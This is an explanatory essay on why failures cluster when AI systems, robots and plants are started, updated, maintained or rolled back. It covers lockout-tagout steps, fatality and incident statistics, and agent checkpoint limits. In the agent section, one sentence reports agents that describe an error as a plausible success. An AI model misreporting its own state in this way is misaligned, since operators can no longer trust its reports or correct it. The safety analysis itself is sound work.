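# Hazards of AI systems during startup, update, maintenance and rollback

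## What transitional states are and why failures may gather in them

AI systems, whether they steer a robot or answer customers' letters, are in ordinary operation most of the time, but the short periods when people start, change, repair or restart them, or return them to an earlier version, carry hazards of their own. In December 2015, investigators believe, a dock coordinator at a water-bottling plant reached under the raised forks of a driverless forklift to remove a strip of plastic that was blocking its sensor. Nobody had triggered the emergency stop, so once the plastic was gone the forklift resumed its task and lowered its forks, killing the coordinator, according to *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a report by the Washington State FACE Program, which investigates deaths at work.

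A *transition*, or transitional state, is the period when a system moves between two intended operating conditions. *Steady state* is ordinary operation with one known version, the usual inputs and all protections active. A system can leave steady state while it is still powered on. The forklift had power and was in automatic mode, and it left steady state when a person stepped in to clear it.

American law on factory machines makes a similar distinction. *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, a standard from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), defines "normal production operations" as using a machine for its intended function. "Servicing and/or maintenance" includes installing, setting up, adjusting, inspecting, cleaning and unjamming. If servicing happens during production, the standard applies only where a worker has to remove or bypass a guard,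 or put part of the body into a danger zone. It doesn't cover small routine adjustments, provided that other measures protect the worker. In practice, the distinction depends on whether the protections used in normal operation still work.

A *model* is the core of an AI system, the part that turns an input such as a photograph or a question into an output. Its behaviour comes from its *weights*, a very large set of numbers learned in training rather than written by hand. The *harness* is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, memory, tools and settings. A model and its harness can together form an *agent*, which *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) describes as an application whose language model plans, uses tools and takes a series of steps for a user. The *state* of a system is everything it is keeping track of at a given moment,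 and a *checkpoint* is a saved copy of that state from which the system can later resume.

The kinds of transition differ in what changes and in what carries over from before:

| Transition | What changes | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | Power comes on; sensors, protections and stored state become available one after another | Code, weights and configuration, unless someone also changed them |
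| Update | Code, weights, configuration, or several of these | Stored state that the old version wrote |
| Maintenance | The people nearby, the guards, often the power, sometimes physical parts | Usually the software |
| Restart | Whatever the system held only in running memory disappears | The version, and whatever the system had saved |
| Rollback | Code, weights, configuration or stored state go back to an earlier point | The outside world, and everything that the saved copy leaves out |

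Real jobs combine these states. An update often ends in a restart, and a repair to a robot arm ends in a startup. A startup can deserve its own check even when nothing has changed. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Introduction to Operational Readiness* calls for a readiness review before every startup of a chemical process, even after a short shutdown in which nobody altered anything. Reviewers check the equipment's lineup and cleanliness, look for leaks, and confirm that the process is isolated from neighbouring systems that are not yet ready.

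### Faults of the transition and faults of the new version

When something breaks during an update, the cause may be a fault in the new version or the way it took over from the old one. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a study of failure reports from programs that run across many computers at once, distinguishes the two cases by whether the fault also appears in a fresh installation. If it does, it belongs to the new version. The paper defines an upgrade failure as one that occurs only during an upgrade, for instance when two versions of the code interact or when the upgrade conflicts with an ordinary operation.

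One of their cases comes from Mesos, software that shares out work among the machines of a cluster. The old version did not write an ID field into its checkpoints, but the new version assumed that every checkpoint had one, so every worker machine in the upgraded cluster went down. A clean machine would have had no old checkpoints to cause the failure.

Rolling back to the old version normally fixes a fault in the new one, but a fault in the transition can persist after the rollback because the upgrade may have left damaged data behind. Testing the new version alone also won't expose a fault that occurs only in the presence of something left by the old version.

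With AI, the line between a fault in the new version and a fault in the transition blurs a little. If a new model gives worse medical advice than its predecessor to patients new to both, the fault is in the new version. If it advises new patients well but misreads the notes its predecessor left in the harness, the fault is in the transition. Instructions are harder to classify because someone may have tuned them to the old model's habits, and whether a "fresh installation" includes them is a matter of definition.

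### How a transition can cause a failure

Five mechanisms could make transitions riskier than steady state. The example that closes each of the next five paragraphs is invented.

People switch off or bypass protections because the work requires it. According to OSHA's manual for inspectors, *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, some of a robot's safeguards may be inactive in manual mode, which is used for repairs that need the power on. Suppose a technician mutes a warehouse robot's collision alarm to recalibrate its camera, but a phone call interrupts the job, and a colleague puts the robot back to work with the alarm still muted. In software, a protection can also stay on but no longer fit the system. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which deals with upgrades to robots and other systems built from AI components, says that a careless upgrade can produce a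 new version whose actions the existing safety policies do not adequately cover.

In a transitional state, parts of a system from different versions, or from different moments, run together. In a rolling upgrade, the machines of a cluster switch over in turn, so old and new versions exchange messages until the last machine has changed. Even if the whole service stops first, the new version still has to work with data the old one stored. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in the database Cassandra that made the new version return two rows to a request for one. The new version could fail to detect where a row ended if the old version had stored the row in a certain position and a user had since deleted its last column. *Why Do Upgrades Fail and What Can We Do About It?* (2009) attributes the weakness to the fact that an upgrade is not a single indivisible step, and so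 can break dependencies that nobody knew about. For example, if a hospital moved its triage software from a five-point to a ten-point urgency scale one server at a time, an old server could rate a patient 5, the top of its scale, and a new server could treat the 5 as middling and move the patient down the queue.

While a system is down, its record of the world goes out of date because the world keeps changing. According to lecture notes on accident analysis from MIT OpenCourseWare, a controller, human or software, chooses its actions from an internal picture of the process it controls, and accidents often occur when that picture is wrong. The controller may then omit a command that safety requires, issue a dangerous one, issue a sound one at the wrong time, or end an action too soon or too late. Suppose a pharmacy's ordering agent crashes at noon, and a pharmacist orders the day's insulin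 by telephone. When the agent restarts at one o'clock, its record from noon shows no insulin on order, so it orders the insulin again.

The code for starting, upgrading and restoring a system rarely runs, so its mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. Zhang and colleagues point out that standard test tools run one version at a time, whereas upgrade faults appear only when two versions run side by side or one after the other. Testing many upgrade paths is also slow, because, as Han and colleagues observe, a storage system can carry out an enormous number of ordinary operations in the time that one upgrade takes. The upgrade tests that developers write by hand cover few of these paths. For example, a bank's engineers might write a script to reload its fraud-detection model from a backup, run it successfully once and forget about it. When they next need the script, it could fail because it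 relies on a storage account that someone closed a year earlier.

People also work closer to the system, and they improvise. Programmers and repairers may have to stand within reach of a powered robot. OSHA warns that under pressure to resume production, they may skip shutdown or startup steps or fail to notice where a colleague is standing. It also warns that long familiarity leads people to put themselves in dangerous positions. In business software, people aren't physically close to the system, but *Why Do Upgrades Fail and What Can We Do About It?* identifies errors in the upgrade procedure as the leading cause of failed upgrades. Suppose the usual release tool is also down during an outage, so an engineer types commands directly into the live system and runs one that names the wrong database without anyone else checking it.

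These mechanisms can combine. In the forklift death, nobody had set the emergency stop, the coordinator was working under the forks, and the sensor registered a clear path. The Washington State FACE Program thinks this was probably because the coordinator was bending or kneeling outside the sensor's field.

### What AI adds

Much of this would hold for any complicated machine. With conventional software, though, an engineer can read the list of changes and roughly predict what will behave differently. New weights come with no such list because the model's behaviour is learned, so people find out what has changed mainly by trying the model.

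An update that improves average performance can still cause a *regression*, a task or behaviour that the old version handled properly and the new one does not. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) compares an improved robot system with its predecessor on matched attempts. The improved system succeeded far more often but failed in a couple of cases that the earlier one had managed, though with so few cases, chance variation between attempts might account for them. Failures at handling objects also rose slightly, partly because the robot got past planning and navigation more often and so had more chances to fail at handling.

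An agent's behaviour depends on more than its weights. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (2026) lists models, tools, data sources, permissions, prompts, workflows and ownership, all of which can change during an agent's life. A supplier who changes a tool may therefore put an agent into a transition its owner never scheduled. If the agent then fails, users who cannot see the logs may not notice until it is too late to recover.

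The same input can also lead to different outputs. Language models commonly choose their words partly at random, and the tools they call may return different results an hour later, so repeating an agent's steps after a failure may not return it to the same state. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from errors, distinguishes restoring a checkpoint from replaying the steps that followed it, since a replay can diverge, for example at a command that depends on the network. The testers check the restored environment against data such as recorded tool outputs, database values and hashes (short fingerprints of the data) before they let the model act. One successful rehearsal of a restart is weaker evidence for an agent than for a program that does the same thing every time.

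A rollback does not undo an agent's *external effects*, the changes it makes beyond its own state, such as a payment or a sent message. The *recovery boundary* is the line between what a checkpoint restores and what it does not. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this boundary can divide the agent's own state, so that a checkpoint restores its conversation or its files but not both. Even a checkpoint restored without error may therefore produce a combination of conversation, files and outside facts that never existed together before.

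Repeating the lost steps does not solve the problem, because an agent that takes an action twice may duplicate a lasting effect. Skipping the action may lose an effect that the model has already seen. *Belayer* (2026) describes this dilemma for agents in training and avoids part of it by preventing them from changing outside systems at all, which is not an option for an agent whose job is to pay invoices.

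These failures can happen even when no component is defective. Many agents run in containers, which are packages that hold a program together with what it needs. The platforms that run containers treat them as disposable, so an update replaces the container and discards the files written inside it. But the frameworks developers use to build agents keep conversations and half-finished work for later. A framework may also allow minutes for running work to wind down, while the platform by default kills the program within seconds. Mastouri and colleagues found that ordinary restarts, replacements and updates broke agents even though the framework and platform each behaved as documented.

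An operator cannot determine whether an agent has returned to service properly by asking it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, describes failures in which the model reports an error as a plausible success, so that the reported state differs from the actual state.

### Reasons for doubt

A plausible mechanism doesn't show how often failures happen during transitions, and transitions may look dangerous only because their failures are more likely to be recorded. Engineers watch updates closely and review those that fail, while a wrong answer during normal operation may leave no trace. Similarly, in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) reports that later death records mention maintenance more often, and suggests that growing attention from safety specialists and more space for the written account may explain the difference.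 Zhang and colleagues found their cases by searching for the word "upgrade", and they acknowledge that upgrade failures are a small share of all failures in distributed systems.

Failures caused by a change are also hard to count because the fault may stay hidden until the system is back in steady state. Zhang and colleagues describe a case from the file system HDFS in which the upgraded version loaded the old data and later saved an incomplete checkpoint. The files were lost only when the system loaded that checkpoint. Sorting failures by when symptoms appear would miss the upgrade's role in this case.

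Faults also develop during long, quiet operation. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe the "bursting" of early adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings as they run. When their inputs varied too little, the settings drifted unnoticed for a long time, until the controller began to swing violently. Learned systems can likewise have failures that never appeared in training and that an unusual input triggers far from any update or restart. People also depart gradually from written procedure while nothing goes wrong, and the gap shows when an unusual demand arises. A restart can be such a demand, and an accident whose causes built up over months of untroubled operation may then be logged as a restart failure.

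## Estimating how much of the risk falls in transitions

A fair test of whether transitions are more dangerous than normal operation needs both a count of failures in each state and a measure of *exposure*, meaning the amount of time or number of occasions when a failure was possible. If maintenance accounts for 60% of a factory's robot accidents and also for 60% of the time in which an accident could happen, an hour of maintenance carries the same risk as an hour of production.

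Suppose a group of machines has N failures in T hours. If a share p of the failures and a share f of the hours fall in transitions, the failure rate is pN/(fT) in transitions and (1 − p)N/((1 − f)T) in steady state. Dividing the transition rate by the steady-state rate removes N and T and leaves the *rate ratio*:

rate ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [f / (1 − f)]

A ratio of 1 means both states carry the same risk per hour, and a ratio of 10 means an hour of transition is ten times as risky. Accident studies usually give p but not f.

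### Robot accidents

Layne looked for deaths caused by robots in the United States by searching a federal register of fatal injuries at work for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then reading each account to confirm that a robot was involved. The search found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017. The accounts of 24 of them (58.5%) mention that someone was maintaining the robot at the time. Seventeen of those accounts describe the work, and in twelve it was unjamming, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These are small interruptions, which staff at a busy plant may not think of as maintenance.

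The share of accounts that mention maintenance rose from 42.1% in 1992–2004 (8 of 19) to 72.7% in 2005–2017 (16 of 22). But the accounts also became more detailed, and the share that name the type of robot rose from 52.6% (10 of 19) to 90.9% (20 of 22). Both shares grew by a factor of about 1.7, so better record-keeping could explain the whole rise in mentions of maintenance. With so few deaths, the match may be a coincidence, and the accounts that name the robot need not be the ones that mention maintenance. Layne treats the maintenance figures as lower bounds because a short account may leave the maintenance out. If so, the later figure is probably closer to the truth for both periods.

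The register's own codes give a much lower number. Only 11 of the 41 deaths carry the code for being caught in running machinery during maintenance or cleaning. A mechanic who fell from a robot, or whom a robot arm struck, would have a different code. The two counts lead to very different rate ratios, as the table shows for several assumed values of f:

| Assumed share of exposure in maintenance (f) | Rate ratio if p = 24/41 | Rate ratio if p = 11/41 |
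|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 13 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Chance adds further uncertainty. Treating the 41 deaths as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 72% for the 58.5% figure. With f fixed at 5%, the ratio then ranges from roughly 15 to 49.

The value of f also depends on whether it is measured in machine time or in the hours people spend near the machine. Suppose a robot cell has power for 100 hours a week and technicians work on it for 5 of them. Then f is 5% of machine time, and Layne's 24 deaths out of 41 would give a ratio of about 27. If a fence keeps everyone away during production, except for 5 hours a week when operators load parts within the robot's reach, f is 50% of the hours people spend near the machine, and the ratio is 1.4.

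Both answers are correct. The ratio for machine time helps a plant manager decide when the cell needs extra supervision. The ratio for people's time compares the risk of an hour of a technician's work beside the robot with that of an hour of an operator's. If the machine-time ratio is high and the people-time ratio is close to 1, maintenance is dangerous mainly because it brings people within the robot's reach, and doing the job from outside the fence would remove most of the danger.

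Nobody measured f for the 41 deaths, but since 24 of them happened during maintenance, the formula implies that maintenance is riskier per unit of exposure than other states if it takes up less than 58.5% of exposure. Few production robots can spend most of their powered hours under repair, so the risk per machine-hour is almost certainly higher during maintenance. We can't tell whether the risk per person-hour is also higher, because technicians may well account for most of the time that people spend beside a fenced robot.

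In larger collections of injuries, the share that falls in transitions depends on how transitions are defined. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) classifies 369 accidents that injured robot operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019. Maintenance accounts for 43% and installation or preparation for 11%. The other 46% happened while the robot was in operation, but the paper describes the work being done as abnormal. Typical cases are removing foreign matter without properly stopping the robot, checking on the products, and dealing with an emergency when the robot suddenly moves. Transitions therefore account for 54% of the accidents if all operation counts as steady state, and nearly all of them if steady state ends when a person reaches into a running robot.

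The wider definition fits how OSHA's standard treats servicing, but it can distort the calculation. An investigator who knows that someone was hurt will look for something unusual about the job, while the same job may appear in the production log as ordinary running the thousand times it was done safely. The accident then counts towards p but the safe repetitions don't count towards f, which inflates the ratio. If a cleared jam counts as a transition in the accident records, every uneventful one must count as a transition in the exposure data too.

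Different kinds of robot also need separate estimates. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders et al., 2024) found 77 robot accidents in severe injury reports to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54, mostly involving amputated fingers or fractures of the head and torso, and mobile robots caused 23, mostly involving broken legs and feet. Mobile robots share the floor with people during normal operation, so people spend more steady-state time near them than near a fenced arm. The same number of maintenance accidents would therefore imply a higher ratio of maintenance risk to steady-state risk per hour of people's time. Sanders and colleagues also looked for patterns in the tasks and call for more structured and detailed accounts in the reports.

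More cases do not help much if the accounts lack detail. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,076 claims, most for minor injuries, each described in one to three sentences. In 32.7% of the claims, reviewers could not tell whether the robot had power, and in 54.8% they could not tell whether it was in a cage. In 202 claims the robot had no power, so it cannot have been in production. Even these are a poor count of maintenance injuries caused by robots, because the claims include strains from lifting robot parts and falls in the workplace.

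### Chemical plants and industrial control systems

Process engineers have studied the hazards of starting and stopping plants for decades, and their figures often serve as evidence about transitions in general. According to the best-known figure, process safety incidents are five times more frequent during startup than in normal operation. It appears in a digest on startups and shutdowns by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), which takes it from a 1995 guideline by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body. The guideline in turn cites a 1992 survey of large property losses. AIChE's *Be Smart* (2020), guidance for plants reopening after the Covid closures, repeats the figure. These publications should therefore be counted as a single piece of evidence, which is more than thirty years old.

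The meaning of "five times" is also unclear. According to the same digest, the Center found that most incidents happen during startup, although startup is a small part of a plant's life. If the hourly risk during startup were five times that of normal operation, most incidents would happen during startup only if it took up more than a sixth of the plant's combined startup and normal operating time. If startup took up 1% of that time, about 5% of incidents would happen then. The original figure may have compared numbers of losses rather than rates, in which case the hourly risk during startup would be far more than five times as high.

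A second common figure does include an estimate of time. *Tame Your Transient Operations* (Scott Ostrowski and Kelly Keim of ExxonMobil Chemical, in Chemical Processing, 2010) says that a typical refinery or petrochemical plant spends less than 10% of its time in transient operations, yet more than half of its process safety incidents occur then. Those numbers imply an incident rate at least 9 times as high as during the rest of the plant's operation. But the category includes emergencies, runaway reactions and losses of containment, as well as planned startups and shutdowns. A loss of containment is often the incident itself, so some incidents count as transient by definition.

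Their article cites work by the consultant I. M. Duguid. A later version, *Analysis of Past Incidents in the Process Industries* (Duguid, 2008), covers 1,000 incidents, 45% of which happened when the plant was not in normal operation. The share was 37% before 1970 and between 42% and 50% in each later period up to 2005, with no steady trend. The database contains only incidents with enough published information, so it isn't a random sample. If f is 10%, a share of 45% gives a ratio of about 7.

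A clearer breakdown comes from two insurance engineers. Jarvis and Goddard (2017), in *An Analysis of Common Causes of Major Losses*, reviewed 100 fires and explosions at oil, gas and petrochemical sites between 1996 and 2015, each of which cost more than $50 million. They define normal operation as steady running within normal limits. Maintenance includes preparing the plant for the work and returning it to service. "Non-routine or infrequent" covers planned but uncommon operations such as startup, and "abnormal or unplanned" covers upsets and emergency actions. They also separate losses in which pipes, vessels or seals gave way, mostly through corrosion, from all others. Their percentages convert into these numbers of losses:

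| Operating mode | Pipe, vessel or seal gave way | Other causes | All losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31 | 5 | 36 |
| Maintenance | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Non-routine or infrequent | 8 | 22 | 30 |
| Abnormal or unplanned | 3 | 14 | 17 |

Startup alone accounts for 19 losses, and switching between pieces of equipment for 9. Startup would be no riskier per hour than normal operation only if plants spent more than half as long starting up as running normally, and continuous plants spend far less time than that on startup. This comparison is the firmest evidence here of a high hourly risk in a transition, because it does not depend on a precise value of f or on counting emergencies as transitions. However, it covers only very expensive fires and explosions, and the engineers classified the cases by judgement from whatever information the insurers had.

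The first column of numbers shows the opposite pattern. When a pipe or vessel failed, the plant was usually running normally, because corrosion continues all the time and leaks can start without warning. In eight of those cases, the changing conditions of a startup exposed damage that had gone unnoticed during steady running. Better startup procedures might have prevented some of these losses, but so might an earlier inspection.

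Switching equipment can also expose a fault that built up during normal operation. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) describes a heat exchanger at a plant in Geismar, Louisiana, that stood isolated as a spare for 16 months. At some point propane got in through a valve that leaked or was opened by mistake. In June 2013 the exchanger exploded about three minutes after hot water began to flow into it, killing two workers. The plant had no written procedure for the switch. Clarke reviews 140 losses up to 2021, but the paper's percentages come from the 2016 version of Jarvis and Goddard's analysis, so they do not confirm it independently.

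The result also depends on whether one counts incidents or casualties. CSB (2005) reported that only three of the 38 significant incidents it had investigated since 1998 (8%) happened during the startup of continuous process equipment, a count that leaves out startups of batch equipment. But those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170. CSB also noted that startups already receive more attention and care than normal processing, so the accident figures measure the risk that remains after that extra care.

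Industrial control systems are closer to AI than pipes are, because they too act on sensor readings through software. The UK Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, analysed failures of such systems in *Out of control* (2003), which keeps the incident analysis of the 1995 edition. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the 34 incidents had these primary causes:

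| Stage at which the main fault arose | Share of 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

These percentages classify incidents by where the fault came from, not by what the system was doing when it failed, so they do not give p. A mistake in the specification may surface years later, in steady running or during a restart. Installation and commissioning, plus changes after commissioning, account for 26%. Adding operation and maintenance would raise that to 41%, but some operation and maintenance faults will have arisen in ordinary running. The other 59% of faults were present before installation began, so even a perfectly managed change process would have left them in place.

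### Software outages and the number of changes

The most widely quoted share for cloud services comes from Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), which attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. The book gives neither the number of outages nor a rule for deciding when a change was the cause. The figure is compatible with the small share that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge for upgrade failures, because outages "due to a change" also include those caused by an ordinary bug in the new version or a mistyped setting.

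Software teams can measure f more easily than factories can because their tools record the time of every change, but they have to decide how long a transition lasts. Suppose a service has 40 outages in a year and its engineers make 200 changes, each on a different day. If 24 outages begin within an hour of a change, p is 60%, f is about 2.3% and the rate ratio is about 64. If the engineers count the full 24 hours after each change, perhaps 30 outages fall inside the windows, but the windows cover 55% of the year and the ratio drops to about 2.5. Engineers who choose a short window miss faults that take time to show, while those who choose a long one attribute outages to changes that would have happened anyway.

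Risk per hour can also stay the same while the number of outages grows. In the same example, if changes caused all 24 of the outages that followed within an hour, the risk per change is 12%. If the team moves to 400 changes a year at the same risk per change, it can expect 48 such outages. The hour after a change would be no more dangerous than before, and the rate ratio would hardly move, but if the other 16 outages stayed the same, the yearly total would rise from 40 to 64. More generally, a team that makes n changes a year, each with a probability q of causing an outage, can expect about n × q of these outages. If n grows, q has to shrink in proportion to keep that number from rising.

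Changing a system more often does not necessarily increase the risk. Splitting one large release into ten small ones may make each much easier to check and less likely to fail. Postponing a security update also carries risk, because the known weakness stays open. Comparing two release schedules requires estimating how many failures the changes in each would be expected to cause and how many they would prevent.

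AI may be increasing n, though the available evidence is indirect. According to a securities filing by the AI developer Anthropic, the amount of code contributed per engineer each day in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 level (reported in Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, October 2026). More code does not necessarily mean more releases, because engineers may write code for an experiment and discard it, or put thousands of lines into a single release. If the number of releases did rise 45-fold, the risk per release would have to fall to about 2% of its earlier level for the number of failures to stay the same. The code figure does not show whether either change happened.

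Outages that happen close together can suggest a common cause even when there is no evidence of one. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency all had outages, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, November 2026) reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

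The same report does describe an indirect connection. AI has found many security flaws, organisations are hurrying to patch them, and a hurried patch can break something. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of patching. That explanation can't be extended to the other outages in the cluster. A single failure also isn't enough to estimate the risk per patch, which would require knowing how many patches organisations installed without trouble in the same period.

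### What the records leave out

Public collections of AI incidents are a poor source for either p or f. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies heavily on press reports. Journalists can often find out what a chatbot told a customer, but they seldom know which version was running or whether the operator had just changed its instructions. Without a recorded version or time of last change, analysts cannot assign an incident to a transition or to steady state. The collections also don't record how many hours AI systems ran, or how many updates and restarts went well.

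The missing incidents could bias the estimate in either direction. The press is unlikely to hear of a faulty update that engineers release to a few users and withdraw within minutes, and omitting such cases makes transitions look safer than they are. Omitting wrong answers that nobody notices in steady state has the opposite effect. One cannot tell which effect is larger without knowing how many cases of each kind are missing.

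An operator can get a better estimate from its own logs if they record when each transition began and ended, including the uneventful ones, and the system's version and state at each failure. Because symptoms can appear long after an update, the logs should also record when each fault entered the system.

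## Isolating a robot for maintenance and restarting it

Most of the robot deaths that Layne found in American records happened during maintenance. The main defence is *lockout-tagout*, which means cutting a machine off from every energy source and locking it off so that it cannot restart while someone works on it. OSHA's 1989 standard requires employers to follow a fixed sequence of steps for doing this.

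### The steps in order

In this invented example, a technician has to replace the gripper on a robot arm. Electric motors move the arm, and compressed air works the gripper.

1. Announce the work. The technician tells the people who operate the robot or work near it, so that nobody mistakes the stopped robot for a fault and tries to restart it.
2. Identify every energy source. Here they are the mains supply, the compressed air, the charge in the controller's capacitors and the weight of the raised arm. Any source that the technician overlooks now will stay live during the repair.
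3. Shut the robot down in the normal way. An abrupt stop could leave the arm holding a heavy part in mid-air.
4. Isolate it. The technician opens the main disconnect switch and closes the air valve, so that neither electricity nor air can reach the robot, whatever the controller does.
5. Lock and tag. The technician fixes a personal padlock, marked with a name, to the switch and another to the valve. A colleague then can't restore the power by mistake.
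6. Release stored energy. The technician lets the air out of the hoses, waits for the capacitors to discharge and lowers the arm onto a support. Otherwise the gripper could snap shut, or the arm could fall, with the power off.
7. Verify. With everyone clear, the technician presses the start button and measures the voltage. This catches a lock on the wrong switch or a second supply that nobody listed.
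8. Do the repair. If energy could build up again, for instance through a leaking valve, the technician keeps checking for it.
9. Clear the area. The technician checks that the robot is intact, takes out the tools and makes sure that everyone is out of reach.
10. Remove the locks. Each person removes only their own, so the power can't return while somebody is still working.
11. Warn people again, then restart. The warning comes after the locks are off and before the robot moves.

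The padlock matters because the person who restores the power is often not the person in danger. OSHA's manual for inspectors describes a maintenance worker who was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally switched on the power, and the robot's arm struck the worker's hand. A lock on the switch would have prevented the injury. Better design might have prevented it too, since switching on a robot's power is not supposed to make it move.

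When several people work on one machine, each puts a personal lock on a shared lockbox or similar device. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes a Japanese case in which a worker started a welding robot while another was still within its reach. The robot pushed the second worker into a fixture, killing them. In another Japanese case, a worker reactivated a robot before getting fully clear of it, and it crushed the worker against a planing machine. A personal lock doesn't prevent that mistake, because its owner is the one restarting the robot. Sanderson and colleagues recommend putting control panels out of the robot's reach.

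A tag on its own is only a warning. OSHA allows tags without locks where a switch or valve cannot take a lock, or where the employer can show that tags and extra measures protect people equally well. If a technician leaves a lock in place after going off site, the employer may remove it only after confirming that the technician has left and making a reasonable effort to contact them. The employer must also make sure the technician knows the lock was removed before they start work there again.

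### Why a stopped robot may not be isolated

An emergency stop, an open gate or a software pause can stop a robot but does not isolate it. OSHA's standard requires an isolating device to block energy physically, as a disconnect switch or closed valve does, and excludes push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices. These devices send a signal, and a fault, a second signal or a colleague can reverse its effect.

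An emergency stop typically leaves the main power supply connected, and anyone can release the button, reset the system and start the robot again. Operators also press the button for everyday stops. According to the machinery-safety firm IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, includes a "normal stop" partly to discourage this.

An *interlock* on the gate stops the robot when someone opens the gate. If a technician enters and a colleague then closes the gate and presses reset, the robot may start with the technician inside.

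A pause can offer even less protection. In a *safety-rated monitored stop*, the motors keep their power while the control system monitors them for movement. According to OSHA's manual, the robot may resume by itself once the system confirms that nobody is in the space, which saves time and reduces wear on the electrical parts. This suits a short production interruption but not a repair. The manual describes a contractor who cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor's signal allowed the robot to resume its path, and it struck the contractor.

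### Working with the power on

Some maintenance jobs can't be done with the power off. If a technician needs power only for a short test, OSHA's standard requires them to clear away the tools, move everyone out, take off the locks, switch on the power and test, then cut the power and lock everything again before continuing. An electrician looking for an intermittent fault may have to repeat these steps many times, and will be tempted to leave the locks off.

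A programmer teaching a robot a new path has to stand close enough to the moving arm to see where the tool goes. OSHA's manual calls for the robot to be in manual mode during this work, with no part moving faster than 250 mm (10 inches) per second. If the programmer takes half a second to react and the arm then stops at once, it travels 125 mm. At a production speed of, say, 2 metres per second, it would travel a metre.

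The programmer also holds an *enabling switch*, often built into the handheld controller (the *teach pendant*). The switch usually has three positions, and the robot can move only while the programmer holds it in the middle one. It is designed to stop the robot if the programmer lets go or squeezes hard, because a frightened person may do either. The switch stops a nearby conveyor or clamp only if the cell's builder has connected it to that equipment.

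These protections don't prevent every mistake. A programmer who tells an overhead robot to move left may see it move right, because the robot's left can be the programmer's right. OSHA's manual also lists an accident in which a robot moved unexpectedly and struck a worker during programming. Possible causes listed in the manual include a poor view of the task and a pendant without an enabling switch. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert from the federal institute for research on workplace safety, recommends that a second person stand ready to switch off the robot whenever someone has to work within its reach.

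*Single point of control* means that a robot accepts commands from only one source at a time, so a start command from the production line's main computer has no effect while the programmer is using the pendant. The final draft of the new ISO standard, which Nelson Shea (2022) previewed for the robot maker Universal Robots in *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011*, required single point of control whenever people run a robot cell locally. ANSI, the American standards body, describes a mode selector with a key that can be removed in each position. A programmer who carries the key into the cell keeps colleagues from switching the robot back to automatic.

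### Four investigated accidents

On July 21, 1984, an experienced die-casting operator in Michigan walked within reach of a robot that was running in automatic mode. Nobody knows why, but he carried an air hose and may have planned to blow scrap metal off the floor. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole meant to limit the arm's movement. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, and he died five days later.

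The operator had not shut the robot down before cleaning. CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985) notes that another employee usually did this cleaning, with the robot on hold. Sanderson and colleagues think the main factor may have been the operator's behaviour, since he had recently taken a week's training and coworkers had warned him. But their description of the site points at least as strongly to inadequate guarding. The gate had an interlock, but a person could walk through a 32-inch gap beside it or a 19-inch gap at the other end of the railing without stopping the robot. After the death, the company replaced the railing with a fence that covered the gaps.

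Co-workers failed several times to move the robot off the operator with its teach pendant, before the director of manufacturing succeeded with a pendant from another robot. Cutting the power might have left the robot where it was. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) has a clause on moving a robot without drive power, and a maintenance crew should know how to do this before anyone goes in.

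Layne summarises a second death. A worker was on top of the robot, looking for tools recently used in maintenance, when an injection-moulding machine, which forms parts from melted plastic, cycled automatically. Nobody had locked out the equipment. The search suggests that the machine had been returned to automatic mode before anyone checked for tools. If so, the crew missed that check after the maintenance and then skipped lockout for the search. The case also shows why the list of energy sources has to include neighbouring machines, since the moulding machine could still have cycled if only the robot had been locked out.

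The forklift that killed a dock coordinator in 2015 had only paused, and nobody had pressed its emergency stop. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, reports that the manufacturer required this step before anyone removed an obstacle. Pressing the button would probably have saved the coordinator, but it would not have supported the raised forks, so full isolation would also have required lowering or blocking them. Among other measures, the investigators recommend that employers copy the manufacturer's requirements into their written procedures and carry out spot checks.

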